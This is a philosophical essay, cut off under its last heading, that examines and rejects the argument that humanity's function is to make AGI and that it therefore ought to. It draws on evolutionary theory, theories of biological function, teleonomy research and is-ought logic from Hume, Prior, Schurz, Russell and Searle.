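Suppose a population has 100 organisms of type A, which leave 2 offspring each, and 100 of type B, which leave 3. They reproduce asexually and the offspring are exactly like their parent, so all the variance in fitness is heritable. Average fitness is 2.5. Each organism's fitness is 0.5 away from the average, so the variance is 0.25, and the theorem predicts an increase of 0.25/2.5 = 0.1. The next generation has 200 As and 300 Bs, so its average fitness is (200 × 2 + 300 × 3)/500 = 2.6, as predicted.

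As B spreads, the variance falls. When everyone is a B, the variance is zero and the average stays at 3, its highest value. So selection removes the variance that drives it.

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* infers from the theorem that "maintaining variance is key to maintaining adaptability". But more variance can simply mean more failures. If 20 sterile organisms replace 10 As and 10 Bs, average fitness falls to 2.25 and the variance more than triples, to about 0.79. The theorem now predicts a much larger increase, 0.35, but that only brings the average back to 2.6. Improvement is faster because selection removes the sterile organisms.

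A better argument for variety is that conditions change. If a new disease kills Bs but not As, a population that kept some As can recover. However, Fisher's theorem leaves out changes in the environment, including those that a spreading type causes, as when taller trees shade their neighbours. Whether to keep less successful variants depends on how likely a change is and how much keeping them holds the population back in the meantime. Jezos and bayeslord go further and recommend encouraging variance "in all variables" of companies, states and other groups, but more variance is undesirable in some variables, such as how an airline's planes land.

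Markets may still be good at finding useful technologies, for reasons that economists can test. The theorem gives no reason to expect the fittest type to be the most intelligent or to use the most energy.

### AI as the next stage of evolution

Several scientists who expect AI to succeed humanity have described this as part of evolution, including the roboticist Hans Moravec in *Mind Children* (1988). Moravec estimated in the book that a computer would need to perform about ten trillion operations a second to match a human brain. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010 and personal computers by about 2030. Supercomputers passed it in the early 2000s, but nobody then had software that could think like a person.

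Moravec also draws an analogy with the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's theory that the first living things were clay crystals and that DNA later took over from them. Culture already carries much of what people pass on to their children, and Moravec thinks machines could carry all of it and so take over from DNA. This would be selection only if the machines reproduced, passed on their differences and outcompeted people. The title of his book, *Mind Children*, may also lead readers to feel that they should welcome such machines, as parents usually want their children to flourish, even when the children outlive and outdo them. But machines could instead succeed people as a conquering army does, and which comparison fits better depends on what the machines did.

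James Lovelock is best known for the Gaia hypothesis, that living things help to keep the Earth fit for life. In *Novacene* (2019), he forecasts an age of electronic beings that think thousands of times faster than humans. He expects them to improve themselves by deliberate rather than natural selection, and to leave plants and animals alive because electronic life would also need a cool planet. Whether anyone should welcome the new age depends heavily on this last prediction, which is uncertain. If mirrors in orbit could cool the Earth with fewer resources than forests, the electronic beings would have one less reason to protect the forests. Lovelock's evaluation of the new age comes from a separate suggestion, that the final objective of intelligent life may be to turn the cosmos into information, but no fact about natural selection gives life a final objective.

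Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which programs learn from reward), gave a more explicit argument in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In the transcript, Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, records four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant point of view about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
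3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence but go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession to AI or AI-augmented humans is inevitable. This is a forecast, and all four steps behind it could be right without the outcome being good. He calls the steps "clear and sure to happen", but someone who gave each a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together only about a 66% chance.

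The first step is true today, but people have sometimes held back without a single authority forcing them to. For example, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Restraining AI will probably be harder, because those chemicals had substitutes and gave no country a military advantage.

The fourth step comes closest to a claim about selection, but it is also the least secure. The most intelligent people are not generally the most powerful, and many brilliant physicists have worked for less brilliant politicians. Sutton could reply that a superintelligence would differ from people as people differ from chimpanzees, whose survival now depends largely on human decisions. That is a serious reason to expect power to shift, but it assumes that the system would want power or that its owners would give it power.

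Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, accepts that machines will surpass people in nearly every ability but doubts that they will replace us. He argues that people want to survive, so nobody will make money by investing in humanity's replacement. This is a good reason to think that few people would replace humanity on purpose. But he also considers the possibility that people might hand over control through a series of convenient compromises. His argument is weaker there, because investors could profit from each compromise.

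In the interview, Sutton gives his forecast and then evaluates the outcome. He asks listeners to take "the point of view of the universe", from which he sees a progression from dust to stars, planets, life and now designed entities. He says that people should be proud of giving rise to this transition, that it is our choice whether to celebrate AIs as our offspring or be horrified by them, and that he wants any change to be voluntary rather than imposed. These remarks make his view more humane, but they do not follow from his four steps. If AI took power by force, all four would still be true, though Sutton would apparently have reason to object.

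Patel agreed with the four steps but resisted the conclusion about pride. He pointed out that a future generation of humans could be Nazis, and that being their ancestors would be no reason to feel comfortable giving them power. He also compared the Industrial Revolution with the Bolshevik Revolution to argue that someone who wants change still needs to know what the change will be.

### Designed systems and selection

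Sutton describes the shift to AI as a move from replication to design. People can make new intelligent beings by having children, without understanding how intelligence works, whereas engineers could change a designed mind deliberately. He suggests that future AIs may design other AIs instead of replicating. If so, AI would come after natural selection without continuing it.

Designed systems are products of selection in a looser sense, because natural selection shaped the human brains that design them. But it did not shape those brains *for* making AGI, since none of our ancestors left more descendants by doing so. Engineers also often train an AI system by adjusting a single model in small steps to reduce its errors. This optimises the model without needing a population of models that reproduce at different rates.

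Selection in the full sense could return through copying. Companies build new systems from old ones, keep what works and drop what does not sell. If the new systems inherit features that make people copy them more, those features will spread. This resembles dog breeding more than natural selection, and breeding has produced pugs, which owners like even though the dogs struggle to breathe. An AI system could similarly spread because it is cheap to run, pleasant to talk to or good at persuading people to keep it. Customers who pay for electricity favour systems that use less of it for each task, so this kind of selection gives little support to P3's claim that AGI would serve a trend towards greater energy use.

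## Deciding whether an effect is a function

Natural selection did not shape human brains for making AGI, but that alone does not refute P4, the claim that making AGI is humanity's function. Some functions don't come from natural selection, such as a corkscrew's function of opening bottles. To test P4, we need an account of what makes one of a thing's effects its function. Philosophers have proposed four main accounts, which differ in how they explain why the heart's function is to pump blood and not to make a thumping sound.

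### Wright's definition

In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright offered a definition broad enough to cover both organs and tools. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on teleology in biology sets it out, the function of X is Z if

- X is there because it does Z, and
- Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, and blood circulates because the hearts are there, so pumping meets both conditions. The thumping sound also occurs because the heart is there, but it is not why animals have hearts.

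Making AGI fails the same condition as thumping. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years, and for nearly all of that time nobody had even thought of AGI, so making it cannot explain why people exist. A new tool can exist because of something it has not yet done, since its inventor expects it to work. But this would be true of humanity only if someone had made us with AGI in mind, and neither thermodynamics nor evolution involves such a maker.

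Critics think Wright's definition counts too many effects as functions. In a well-known counterexample from the philosopher Christopher Boorse, a scientist notices a leak in a hose that carries chlorine, but the gas knocks him out before he can mend it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, and the gas escapes because the leak is there. By Wright's definition, the leak's function is to release gas, though most people would call it a fault. Similarly, if sales of AI pay for more AI, that may explain why the industry exists, but it doesn't show that the industry is doing what it is supposed to do.

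### The selected-effect theory

Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and others avoid the problem of the leaking hose by tying functions to natural selection. On their theory, a trait's function is the effect for which selection favoured the trait's ancestors. The leak has no function because it has no ancestors for selection to have favoured. The heart's function is pumping because selection favoured ancestral hearts for that effect, and not for their thump, which is mostly the sound of valves closing.

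Making AGI is not humanity's function in this sense, because none of our ancestors left more descendants by making it. That would still be true if a laboratory made AGI tomorrow.

One reply is that functions change. Feathers may have spread first because they helped in courtship, then because they kept animals warm, and finally because they helped them fly. Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba called such a change *exaptation*. Perhaps human intelligence, which evolved for other reasons, has similarly become a means of making AGI. But on the selected-effect theory, flight became a function of feathers only after flying had helped feathered animals leave more young, so the first glides were only a lucky effect.

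A better reply compares making AGI to an antibody. An antibody against a new virus has no ancestors that fought that virus, yet its function is plainly to fight it. Millikan calls this a *derived* function. Selection favoured immune systems that make antibodies to fit whatever infects the body, and each new antibody gets its function from the system that made it. Selection also favoured brains that find new solutions to problems, so making AGI might get a function from the human brain in the same way.

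This is probably the best case for P4 on the selected-effect theory, but the brain could pass on a function to AGI only if making AGI did the sort of thing for which selection favoured brains, such as helping people to stay alive and raise children. Fishing nets and vaccines do this too, so AGI would be one of many inventions with such a function. Immune systems sometimes make antibodies that attack the body's own joints. These have the same origin as the useful ones, but attacking joints is not their function, because selection never favoured immune systems for doing that. In the same way, if an AGI replaced humanity, that would not be its function, even though human brains had made it.

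Making AGI could also become a function later. Farmers have bred dairy cows for their milk for many generations, so a dairy cow's huge udder is arguably for supplying people with milk, although her wild ancestors' udders were not. If AGI systems one day bred people for their skill at building AGI, something like P4 would become true of those people's descendants, though they would have good reason to object to it.

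A common objection to the selected-effect theory is that people recognised functions long before they knew about natural selection. William Harvey identified the heart's function in 1616, more than two centuries before Darwin published. Millikan replies that she is defining a technical term for modern biology, not reporting what Harvey meant. Neander replies that she is analysing the concept today's biologists use. Still, Harvey did find out what the heart contributes to the body, and a supporter of P4 might hope to find out in the same way what humanity contributes to something larger.

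### The causal-role theory

Robert Cummins built a theory of function on that kind of contribution in 1975. A causal-role function is what a part contributes to some capacity of a larger system that an observer wants to explain. Identifying it helps explain how the system works, not why the part is there. The body can deliver oxygen to its tissues partly because the heart pumps blood, and the heart can pump partly because its valves stop the blood from flowing backwards, but the thump contributes to neither capacity.

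However, the heart's thump does contribute to other capacities. A clinic can detect faulty heart valves partly because a damaged valve changes the sound and a doctor can hear the change. In that system, the sound has a function. Cummins's theory therefore separates pumping from thumping only after an observer has chosen what to explain.

P4 easily passes this test. If we want to explain how the Earth could come to produce AGI, people will have a large part in the explanation, since they design the chips and write the programs. But humanity has a great many other functions by the same test:

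- In the atmosphere's capacity to trap heat, its function is to emit carbon dioxide.
- In a coastal town's capacity to support gulls, its function is to supply landfill.
- In the malaria parasite's capacity to spread, its function is to carry the parasite from one mosquito to the next.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry acknowledges that the theory can give parts a function in causing disease or death. Some philosophers consider this a strength, while others think it shows how far the theory departs from biological practice. For P4, it means that "making AGI is a function of humanity" is trivially true, but nothing supports the claim that it is *the* function of humanity.

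Admitting only complex capacities might rule out the gulls, but it would still admit the spread of malaria, which requires the parasite to change form several times in two different hosts. If we insist on the largest system and the capacity is the universe's production of entropy, humanity's contribution is minute, and AGI would be a less effective contribution than throwing gravel into a black hole. Someone might instead pick the universe's capacity to become more intelligent, on the grounds that intelligence matters more than gulls. That may be sensible, but the function then depends on a prior judgement about value, so P4 can't be used to show that we should promote intelligence.

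### The organisational theory

On the organisational theory, a part has a function if what it does helps to maintain a complex system, and the system keeps the part in existence. The heart pumps blood round the body, and some of that blood brings the heart muscle the oxygen it needs to keep beating. The thumping sound it makes does not normally help to keep the body alive. It might do so once, if a doctor heard something odd and operated in time, but supporters can reply that this is not a regular part of how a body maintains itself.

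*With Kant, Beyond Kant* connects this approach with Immanuel Kant's description of a living thing as "organised and self-organising". The organisational theory concentrates on what an organism does to keep itself going, rather than on how well its parts suit their work, which fascinated Darwin and is the focus of theories based on selection. It therefore doesn't require a history of selection, and some versions count contributions that a part is likely to make in the future. This makes it more promising for P4 than the selected-effect theory, which would require ancestors who made AGI.

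Supporters of P4 need to find a larger system that maintains humanity and that AGI would help maintain. The biosphere and the flow of energy from the Sun both keep people alive, but the biosphere lasted more than three billion years without AGI, and AGI does nothing to keep the Sun shining.

Industrial civilisation is a better candidate. It provides most people with food, medicine and heating, and AGI might help maintain it by stopping epidemics or designing better power stations. Zhu and Zhu's argument from survival would apply here. If AGI did these things, making and looking after it could be a function of the people involved, much as running a water supply is.

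But AGI might maintain a civilisation that no longer maintained people. Some wasps lay their eggs inside a living caterpillar, and the larvae eat it from within. The caterpillar helps keep the wasps alive, but on the organisational theory feeding them is not its function, because the wasps do nothing to keep the caterpillar alive. Humanity would be in the caterpillar's position if it were replaced by AI. AI successionists are willing to accept that outcome, but P4 would fail if it happened.

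So the engineer couldn't tell whether making AGI was humanity's function in this sense until she found out whether AGI was likely to keep people alive and well. She would want to know that anyway, and P4 doesn't help her find out.

### Teleonomy

One version of the argument for P4 relies on *teleonomy*, the apparent goal-directedness of living things. The biologist Colin Pittendrigh coined the word in 1958, when many of his colleagues were nervous about mentioning goals. They would write that a turtle came ashore *and* laid its eggs, but not that it came ashore *to* lay them, in case this implied that a future event had caused a present one. Pittendrigh wanted a word that described behaviour directed at an end without implying this.

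The idea drew heavily on cybernetics, the study of control by feedback. A person who gets too cold shivers until she warms up. Feedback explains how her body keeps its temperature steady, natural selection explains why there are bodies with this kind of feedback, and neither explanation involves foresight.

For humanity to be directed at AGI in this sense, it would need some equivalent of shivering, a mechanism that responds to a lack of AGI by producing more effort towards it. A company that aims to build AGI has one, since its managers replace researchers who leave. But that goal belongs to the company and the people who chose it, while other people campaign against it. When governments cut funding for AI research in the 1970s, most people never noticed, and humanity as a whole did not increase its efforts to compensate.

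The biologist Ernst Mayr, who did much to spread the term, took care over its limits. INTERS, an online encyclopedia of religion and science, lists five things that he thought people mean by "teleological". We can fit an example to each:

| Mayr's category | Example |
|---|---|
| Teleomatic: following physical laws, with no goal | A red-hot iron bar cools to room temperature |
| Teleonomic: following an inbuilt programme | A fertilised egg develops into a chick |
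| Intentional behaviour | An engineer plans a new chip |
| Adapted systems, which aid survival without having a goal | A heart pumps blood |
| Cosmic teleology: a direction for a whole system | The universe moves towards intelligence |

P1 belongs in the first row because heat flow and entropy production need no programme. Teleonomy belongs in the second row. Evidence that eggs and turtles follow programmes does not show that the universe does, and Mayr himself held that evolution is not teleonomic because he knew of no evidence that evolving lineages seek goals. P4, as its supporters use it, belongs in the last row.

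Corning, Kauffman and colleagues (2023) make a bolder claim for teleonomy in *Evolution ‘On Purpose’*. They argue that the goal-directedness of living things is real and has greatly influenced the course of evolution. This is plausible in some cases. For example, beavers that build dams change the conditions in which later beavers live and reproduce. But these goals are internal to organisms, and dam-building can influence the evolution of beavers without giving the species a purpose. If human goals influence evolution in the same way, the relevant goals are whatever people actually pursue, such as feeding their families, and only a few people aim to make AGI.

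### What malfunction means

P5b, the premise that a thing ought to perform its function, makes sense only if things can fail to perform their functions. On the selected-effect theory, they can. A heart with a hole between its chambers may pump too little blood to keep a person alive, but it is malfunctioning because selection favoured hearts for pumping blood. On the causal-role theory, a heart that does not circulate enough blood lacks the function of doing so. Cummins accepted this and saw no need for a theory of function to explain malfunction.

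Even the selected-effect theory may have trouble explaining malfunction. Paul Davies argues that if biologists define a heart by its function, something that cannot pump is not a heart, so it can't be a malfunctioning one. Ema Sullivan-Bissett answers by including structure in the definition. An organ with the right chambers and valves, for example, could count as a heart even if it cannot pump.

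The disagreement about malfunction is a serious problem for the step from P4 to C. The selected-effect theory provides a standard that things can fail to meet, but P4 is false on that theory, unless making AGI might count as a derived function. P4 is easy to establish on the causal-role theory, but if humanity never made AGI, it would merely lack one of its possible roles, and nothing would have gone wrong. An argument that takes P4 from Cummins and a standard of success from Millikan uses "function" in two senses. The organisational theory could support both P4 and a standard of success, but only if AGI helped to keep humanity going.

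Even when a part malfunctions, nobody has necessarily done anything wrong. A cardiologist who says a patient's heart ought to be pumping more isn't blaming the heart or the patient. Most people understand this about animals. *The Moral Consequences of Teleological Beliefs About the Human Species* (Lewry, Kelemen and Lombrozo, 2023) describes an earlier experiment on zebras. People who explained the stripes as camouflage were more likely to think that a zebra ought to have them, but they did not think that a zebra without stripes had done something wrong.

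People seem to be less careful about their own species. Lewry and colleagues recruited 188 adults in the United States and asked 101 of them whether statements such as "humans exist to procreate and perpetuate the species" were true. On average, they accepted 43% of these statements, most often the ones about reproduction. The other 87 judged plain descriptions, such as that humans procreate, and accepted 86%. All the participants also judged whether failing to do each thing was immoral or neutral. Those who accepted more purposes condemned more failures, though belief about purpose accounted for only about 11% of the variation in condemnation. Accepting the plain descriptions made no detectable difference.

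In a follow-up with invented alien species, beliefs about purpose and moral judgments influenced each other. Participants who heard that a species existed to do something were more likely to condemn members that didn't do it. Those who heard that it was wrong not to do something were more likely to conclude that the species existed to do it. The second result is a problem for anyone who finds P4 obvious, because someone who already thinks that building AGI is important may, for that reason alone, find it easier to believe that humanity exists to build it.

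### Why purpose explanations can seem right

Training in science does not remove the attraction of such beliefs. In *Professional Physical Scientists Display Tenacious Teleological Tendencies*, Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013) asked 80 physical scientists from leading American universities to judge 100 one-sentence explanations true or false. Some gave natural things a purpose that science does not support, such as the claim that trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe. Others were control statements to check that the participants were reading properly. Half the scientists had just over three seconds for each statement, and the rest had no time limit.

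The scientists with a time limit accepted 29% of the false purpose explanations, compared with 15% for those without one. Their accuracy on the control statements remained high, so they were not just guessing or agreeing with everything. Undergraduates and members of the public also accepted more false purpose explanations under time pressure, and accepted more than the scientists overall.

A second study compared the scientists with academics in the humanities. The Psychologist reported that time pressure had the same effect on the humanities scholars, and that they accepted no more of the false explanations than the scientists did. Long education of any kind may therefore help people to reject these explanations, but specialising in physics or chemistry does not seem to help further.

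Kelemen and colleagues think the results suggest that explaining things by their purposes is a default that people learn to override. If so, P4 sounding right is poor evidence for it, even when it sounds right to a physicist. "Humanity exists so that there can be AGI" has the same form as the statement about trees and oxygen.

The experiments do not show that P4 is false. The explanation about trees is false because of how photosynthesis evolved, not because people find it tempting, and some tempting purpose explanations are true, such as that birds have wings for flying. The experiments also do not show why any particular writer accepts P4, since the participants never judged a statement about AGI and the writers had far longer than three seconds to think. However, the scientists who had no time limit still accepted about one in seven of the false explanations, so extra time would not have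 fully protected the writers.

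## Testing whether an ought follows from an is

Even if P1 to P4 were all true, a defender of the argument would still have to show that C, the claim that humanity ought to make AGI, follows from them. An argument is *valid* if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. P1 to P4 are about heat, evolution and functions, whereas C is about what people ought to do. Many philosophers think that no argument of this kind is valid, a thesis they call *Hume's law*.

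### What Hume meant

Hume's law comes from a passage in Book 3, Part 1, Section 1 of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), where Hume complains that moralists move from "is" to "ought" without explanation. They begin by proving that God exists or by making observations about human affairs, and then start saying what ought to be done. He calls the change "imperceptible" but of the greatest importance. It "seems altogether inconceivable" to him that anyone could deduce an "ought" from relations of an entirely different kind.

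Hume asks for an explanation of how an "ought" can follow from an "is" but does not state outright that there can't be one, so readers disagree about how much he meant to deny. He may have been denying only that logic leads from "is" to "ought", or he may also have been denying that any definition does. Logic alone ignores the meanings of ordinary words. If Fritz is a bachelor, it follows that he has no wife, but only because of what "bachelor" means.

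Pigden (2010), in *On the Triviality of Hume's Law*, argues for the weaker reading because Hume himself offered a definition of this kind. Hume defined a virtue as whatever quality of mind gives a spectator "the pleasing sentiment of approbation", so on his definition, facts about what spectators approve of are enough to establish which qualities are virtues. Philosophy Now's *Hume on Is and Ought* adds that Hume never argues that the deduction is inconceivable. He seems to assume this, as he might if his point was only that the conclusion of a logical argument can't contain anything missing from its premises.

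If Pigden is right, Hume's point does not rule out the defender proposing a definition, such as that "good" means "what nature tends towards". But this would be P5a in another form, and she would have to show that the definition was correct.

### Prior's counterexamples

The New Zealand logician Arthur Prior defended Hume's law when he was young, but in 1960 he published a set of arguments that seem to refute it. The best known is this:

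1. Tea-drinking is common in England.
2. Therefore, either tea-drinking is common in England or every New Zealander ought to be shot.

The argument is valid because an "either … or" sentence is true whenever one of its halves is true. If the conclusion is a moral sentence, Prior has derived an ought from an is.

A supporter of Hume's law may protest that the conclusion isn't really moral, because a fact about tea is enough to make it true. But then Prior can use the same sentence as a premise:

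1. Tea-drinking is not common in England.
2. Either tea-drinking is common in England or every New Zealander ought to be shot.
3. Therefore, every New Zealander ought to be shot.

This argument is also valid, and its conclusion is certainly moral, but neither premise is moral by the supporter's classification. So if every sentence must be either moral or non-moral, Hume's law fails however we classify the sentence about tea and New Zealanders.

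Prior also gave examples that do not use "or". If no man is over 20 feet tall, it follows that no man over 20 feet tall ought to sit in an ordinary chair. And if undertakers are church officers, then undertakers ought to be reverent if church officers ought to be.

Limiting the law to purely moral conclusions in order to save it would leave out many of the sentences that matter in ethics, because they are mixed, such as "If she promised to come, she ought to come." P5b is also mixed, since it connects a thing's function with what it ought to do. The limited law would therefore not rule out deriving P5b from the facts of biology and then using it to reach C.

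### Schurz's theorem about idle oughts

Prior's first argument would still be valid if its conclusion ended "or every New Zealander ought *not* to be shot", so nobody could use it to decide how to treat a New Zealander. Gerhard Schurz proved in *The Is-Ought Problem* (1997) that this holds very generally. If a conclusion containing an "ought" follows from purely descriptive premises, replacing what the "ought" applies to with something else, including its opposite, leaves the argument valid.

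Schurz works in *deontic logic*, the logic of obligation and permission. Logicians there usually treat "It ought to be that A" as true if A holds in every *ideal world*, meaning every possible situation in which things are as they should be. The full proof covers a huge range of logical systems, but the idea behind it is fairly simple:

1. Suppose the original argument is valid, but the version with a replacement is not. There must then be a case in which the premises are true and the altered conclusion is false.
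2. The premises contain no "ought", so they do not depend on what happens in the ideal worlds.
3. We can therefore change what is true in the ideal worlds and leave everything that the premises describe alone. We make the original phrase apply there exactly where the replacement did.
4. The original conclusion is now false, as the altered one was, while the premises are still true. But then the original argument was not valid after all, which contradicts what we supposed.

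Suppose that in the AGI argument, C followed from P1 to P4. By Schurz's theorem, "Humanity ought *not* to make AGI" would follow from them too. In standard deontic logic, nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden, so the premises could not all be true together. C therefore does not follow from P1 to P4 unless they contradict one another.

The theorem depends on several assumptions. Schurz treats "ought" as a logical word, like "not" or "necessarily", which attaches to whole sentences and obeys fixed rules. Pigden rejects this approach, known as deontic logic, and reaches a similar result by treating "ought" as an ordinary word. On his account, Prior could equally have concluded that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs. Pigden thinks Hume's law is no more mysterious than the fact that no one can derive a substantial conclusion about hedgehogs from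 premises that do not mention them.

The logic must also exclude the identity sign. Otherwise one could start from "It ought to be that Mark Twain is Mark Twain", which these systems count as a logical truth, and use the fact that Twain was Samuel Clemens to derive that Twain ought to be Clemens.

The most important assumption here is that the logic contains no built-in bridge principles, which link what is inside an "ought" to what is outside it. The most familiar is that "ought" implies "can". If we accept this as a rule of logic, then from the fact that nobody can swim the Atlantic in an hour, it follows that nobody has a duty to. Schurz found that the most plausible bridge principles do little to help derive an "ought" from an "is", because they yield a duty to do something only when the facts also imply that people do it. They cannot establish a duty to do something that might otherwise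 go undone.

A simpler law could also apply to C, because C is not a mixed sentence. In *Is, Ought, and Cut*, Gratzl and Pavlović (2023) proved for a range of deontic logics that no purely normative conclusion follows from purely descriptive premises, except trivially. This law is less general than Schurz's theorem about idle oughts, since Schurz had shown that it fails in some other systems.

### Russell's barriers

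Most people accept that facts about the past alone don't entail what will happen tomorrow. But Prior's method produces an apparent counterexample to this rule too. "It rained yesterday" entails "Either it rained yesterday or it will snow tomorrow", which seems to be partly about the future. Gillian Russell, in *How to Prove Hume's Law* (2022), treats this rule and Hume's law as *barriers to entailment*, rules that premises of one kind never entail conclusions of another. Other barriers block inferences from particular facts to universal claims, and from what is so to what must be so. Prior's method produces apparent counterexamples to these rules as well, but few people would give up the rules for that reason, so Russell thinks the right response is to state them more carefully.

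Her proof relies on changing one feature of a possible situation while holding the rest fixed. For the barrier between past and future, she keeps the past and present and swaps in a different future. This can turn "It will snow tomorrow" from true to false, but it can't affect "It rained yesterday". For Hume's law, she keeps all the facts and changes only which possible worlds count as ideal. She calls a sentence *normative* if some change in which worlds are ideal could turn it from true to false. A set of premises is *descriptive* if no such change could make any of them false when all of them are true.

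The rest takes three steps:

1. Take a situation in which the descriptive premises are true, and suppose that some change of ideals would make the conclusion false.
2. Make the change. The premises are descriptive, so they are still true.
3. The premises are now true and the conclusion is false, so the argument is invalid.

The law therefore needs an exception for cases in which the premises ensure that changing the ideals cannot make the conclusion false. Prior's first argument is such a case, because the "either … or" sentence stays true whatever the ideals are, as long as tea-drinking is common in England. The premises of his second argument, taken together, are not descriptive. If tea-drinking is *not* common, the "either … or" sentence is true only if New Zealanders are shot in all the ideal worlds, so changing the ideals can make it false.

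The exception covers every valid argument from descriptive premises, because a change of ideals leaves such premises true and so must leave any conclusion that follows from them true as well. The theorem therefore does not by itself show that any particular argument is invalid. It does provide a good way to test an argument, which is to find a situation in which the premises are true and check whether a change of ideals could make the conclusion false.

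Russell later proved five barriers within a single system of logic in *Barriers to Entailment* (2023). According to Pigden's (2025) review of the book, the barrier between past and future now rules out an inference if the premises would be true whatever the future held, but the premises and conclusion together could be false in some futures. If it rained yesterday, "It rained yesterday" stays true whatever happens next. If we add "It will snow tomorrow", the truth of the pair depends on tomorrow's weather, so the forecast does not follow. If we instead add "Either it rained yesterday or it will snow tomorrow", the pair is true in every future in which yesterday's rain is a fact, so Prior's example is not a counterexample to the barrier.

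Unlike Schurz, Russell does not need a list of moral words, and her proof works even if "ought" implies "can". But she assumes that the ideals can vary freely while the facts stay the same. Someone who believes that the facts determine what is good may object that the ideals cannot change unless the facts do. Pigden replies that even if certain facts guarantee that something is good, the statement linking them is not a truth of logic, and Hume's law is only about what follows by logic.

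### Searle's derivation from promising

The most famous attempt to derive an ought from an is does not use Prior's tricks, and its conclusion tells someone to do something in particular. Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, starts from a remark by a man named Jones and goes through five steps. He adds some premises on the way:

| Step | What Searle adds to reach it |
|---|---|
| 1. Jones says, "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars." | Nothing, since anyone present could observe it |
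| 2. Jones has promised to pay Smith. | In suitable conditions, saying these words is making a promise, and the conditions hold: Jones is serious, sober, not acting in a play and so on |
| 3. Jones has placed himself under an obligation to pay. | To promise is, by definition, to place oneself under an obligation |
| 4. Jones is under an obligation to pay. | Someone who has placed himself under an obligation is under it, other things being equal, and they are equal |
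| 5. Jones ought to pay. | People ought to do what they are under an obligation to do, other things being equal, and they are equal |

Searle claims that everything in the right-hand column is a fact, a definition or a report of how people use words. He also insists that, in step 5, Jones ought to pay regardless of what he wants, not just if he wants to keep Smith's friendship.

The phrase "other things being equal" may seem to contain a hidden value judgement, because deciding whether something outweighs a promise often requires one. Searle answers that no such judgement is needed when nobody has a reason to offer against paying. If critics are still not satisfied, Searle would move the phrase into the conclusion, which would still be an ought: "Other things being equal, Jones ought to pay."

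A more serious objection is that the derivation relies on accepting the institution of promising. An anthropologist could conclude that Jones had done what the locals call promising, and that according to them he ought to pay, without believing herself that he ought to. Searle replies that the anthropologist's version is a different argument and does not make his own invalid. He also distinguishes asking whether we should have the institution at all from asking, within it, whether people should keep their promises. He thinks the second question is as trivial as asking whether triangles have three sides.

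Grünberg, in *An Analysis of John R. Searle's How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, accepts the definition in step 3 but argues that the problem is in step 2. If the premise about Jones's words only reports how English speakers talk, it follows only that *according to English speakers* Jones ought to pay. If the premise also commits whoever asserts it to the obligation, it is already a value judgement. Grünberg considers whether the premise might instead be true by definition, but thinks that breaking a promise would then be a kind of grammatical mistake, which he finds ridiculous. Sikora (1975) similarly grants that a promise entails an obligation, but denies that facts alone can settle whether someone has promised.

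Under the old code of duelling, a gentleman who received a proper challenge was obliged to fight. Someone could set out the code's definitions, observe that a man had received a challenge and derive that he ought to fight. Most people today would reject that conclusion. They can deny that the code created any obligation, without having to argue that another duty outweighed it. Promising is a far better institution than duelling, but that is a value judgement, and Searle's derivation does not supply it.

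Even if Searle is right, his reasoning supports the AGI argument only if humanity has done something like making a promise. His conditions for a promise include a speaker who knows what she is doing and someone she is speaking to. Nobody has the authority to make promises for all humanity, and nature cannot hear a promise or release anyone from it. Having a function does not involve making a commitment either, since a heart has the function of pumping but cannot commit to anything.

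Enjoying the benefits of evolution, such as large brains, does not amount to accepting its terms, though a defender might say it does. Accepting terms requires an offer and some chance to refuse it, and people get their brains before they can accept or refuse anything. The engineer who is wondering about a job *could* acquire an obligation of Searle's kind by signing a contract. But that obligation would come from her signature, so it would give her no reason to sign, and it would end when she had worked out her notice.

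### The AGI argument in symbols

Let *m* be the sentence "Humanity makes AGI". We can write ◇*m* for "It is possible that *m*" and O*m* for "It ought to be that *m*". F(*x*, *y*) means that doing *y* is the function of *x*. T, E and B are short for the remaining claims, which do not need to be broken down further:

- P1: T (physical processes favour states that produce more entropy)
- P2: E (evolution serves this tendency by producing intelligence)
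- P3: ◇*m* and B (humanity can make AGI, which would serve the tendency better)
- P4: F(humanity, making AGI)
- C: O*m*

Russell's test shows that the inference from P1 to P4 to C is invalid. P1 to P4 can all be true in two possible worlds, one where humanity makes AGI and one where it could but does not. If only the world without AGI is ideal, C is false, even though the physics, the biology and humanity's function are unchanged.

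One way to resist this result is to deny that the world without AGI is possible, because AGI is inevitable. That claim goes beyond P3, but if we add it as a premise, C does follow in Russell's logic, where whatever is true in all possible worlds is true in all the ideal ones. By the same reasoning, though, two and two ought to make four. And if the total entropy of an isolated glass of water inevitably doesn't fall, then it ought not to fall. Nobody can use an ought of this sort as advice, because nobody could fail to comply with it.

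The other way is to say that "function" in P4 already includes an ought, so that humanity would be failing at something if it did not make AGI. P4 would then be false in the world just described, so the test would not show that C doesn't follow from it. But P4 would no longer be a finding of biology. P1 to P3 would still be purely descriptive, and the same test would show that P4, read this way, did not follow from them.

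If we add P5b, the argument becomes valid:

- P5b: For every *x* and *y*, if F(*x*, *y*), then *x* ought to do *y*.
- So if making AGI is humanity's function, humanity ought to make AGI.
- Making AGI is humanity's function (P4).
- So humanity ought to make AGI (C).

P1 to P3 have dropped out, because their only job was to support P4.

The argument using P5a needs an additional principle, about means, to reach C. If what nature tends towards is good, and nature tends towards producing more entropy, then producing more entropy is good. Schurz considers the principle that if something ought to happen and cannot happen without something else, the other thing ought to happen too. But this principle does not apply here, because entropy production can rise without AGI, for example if people cover a desert with black plastic. The defender has to say instead that people ought to use the *best* available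 means to what is good when nothing outweighs it, and that AGI is the best means. This argument is valid, but alternatives such as dropping gravel into a black hole make it hard to defend the claim that AGI is the best means.

### What the gap settles

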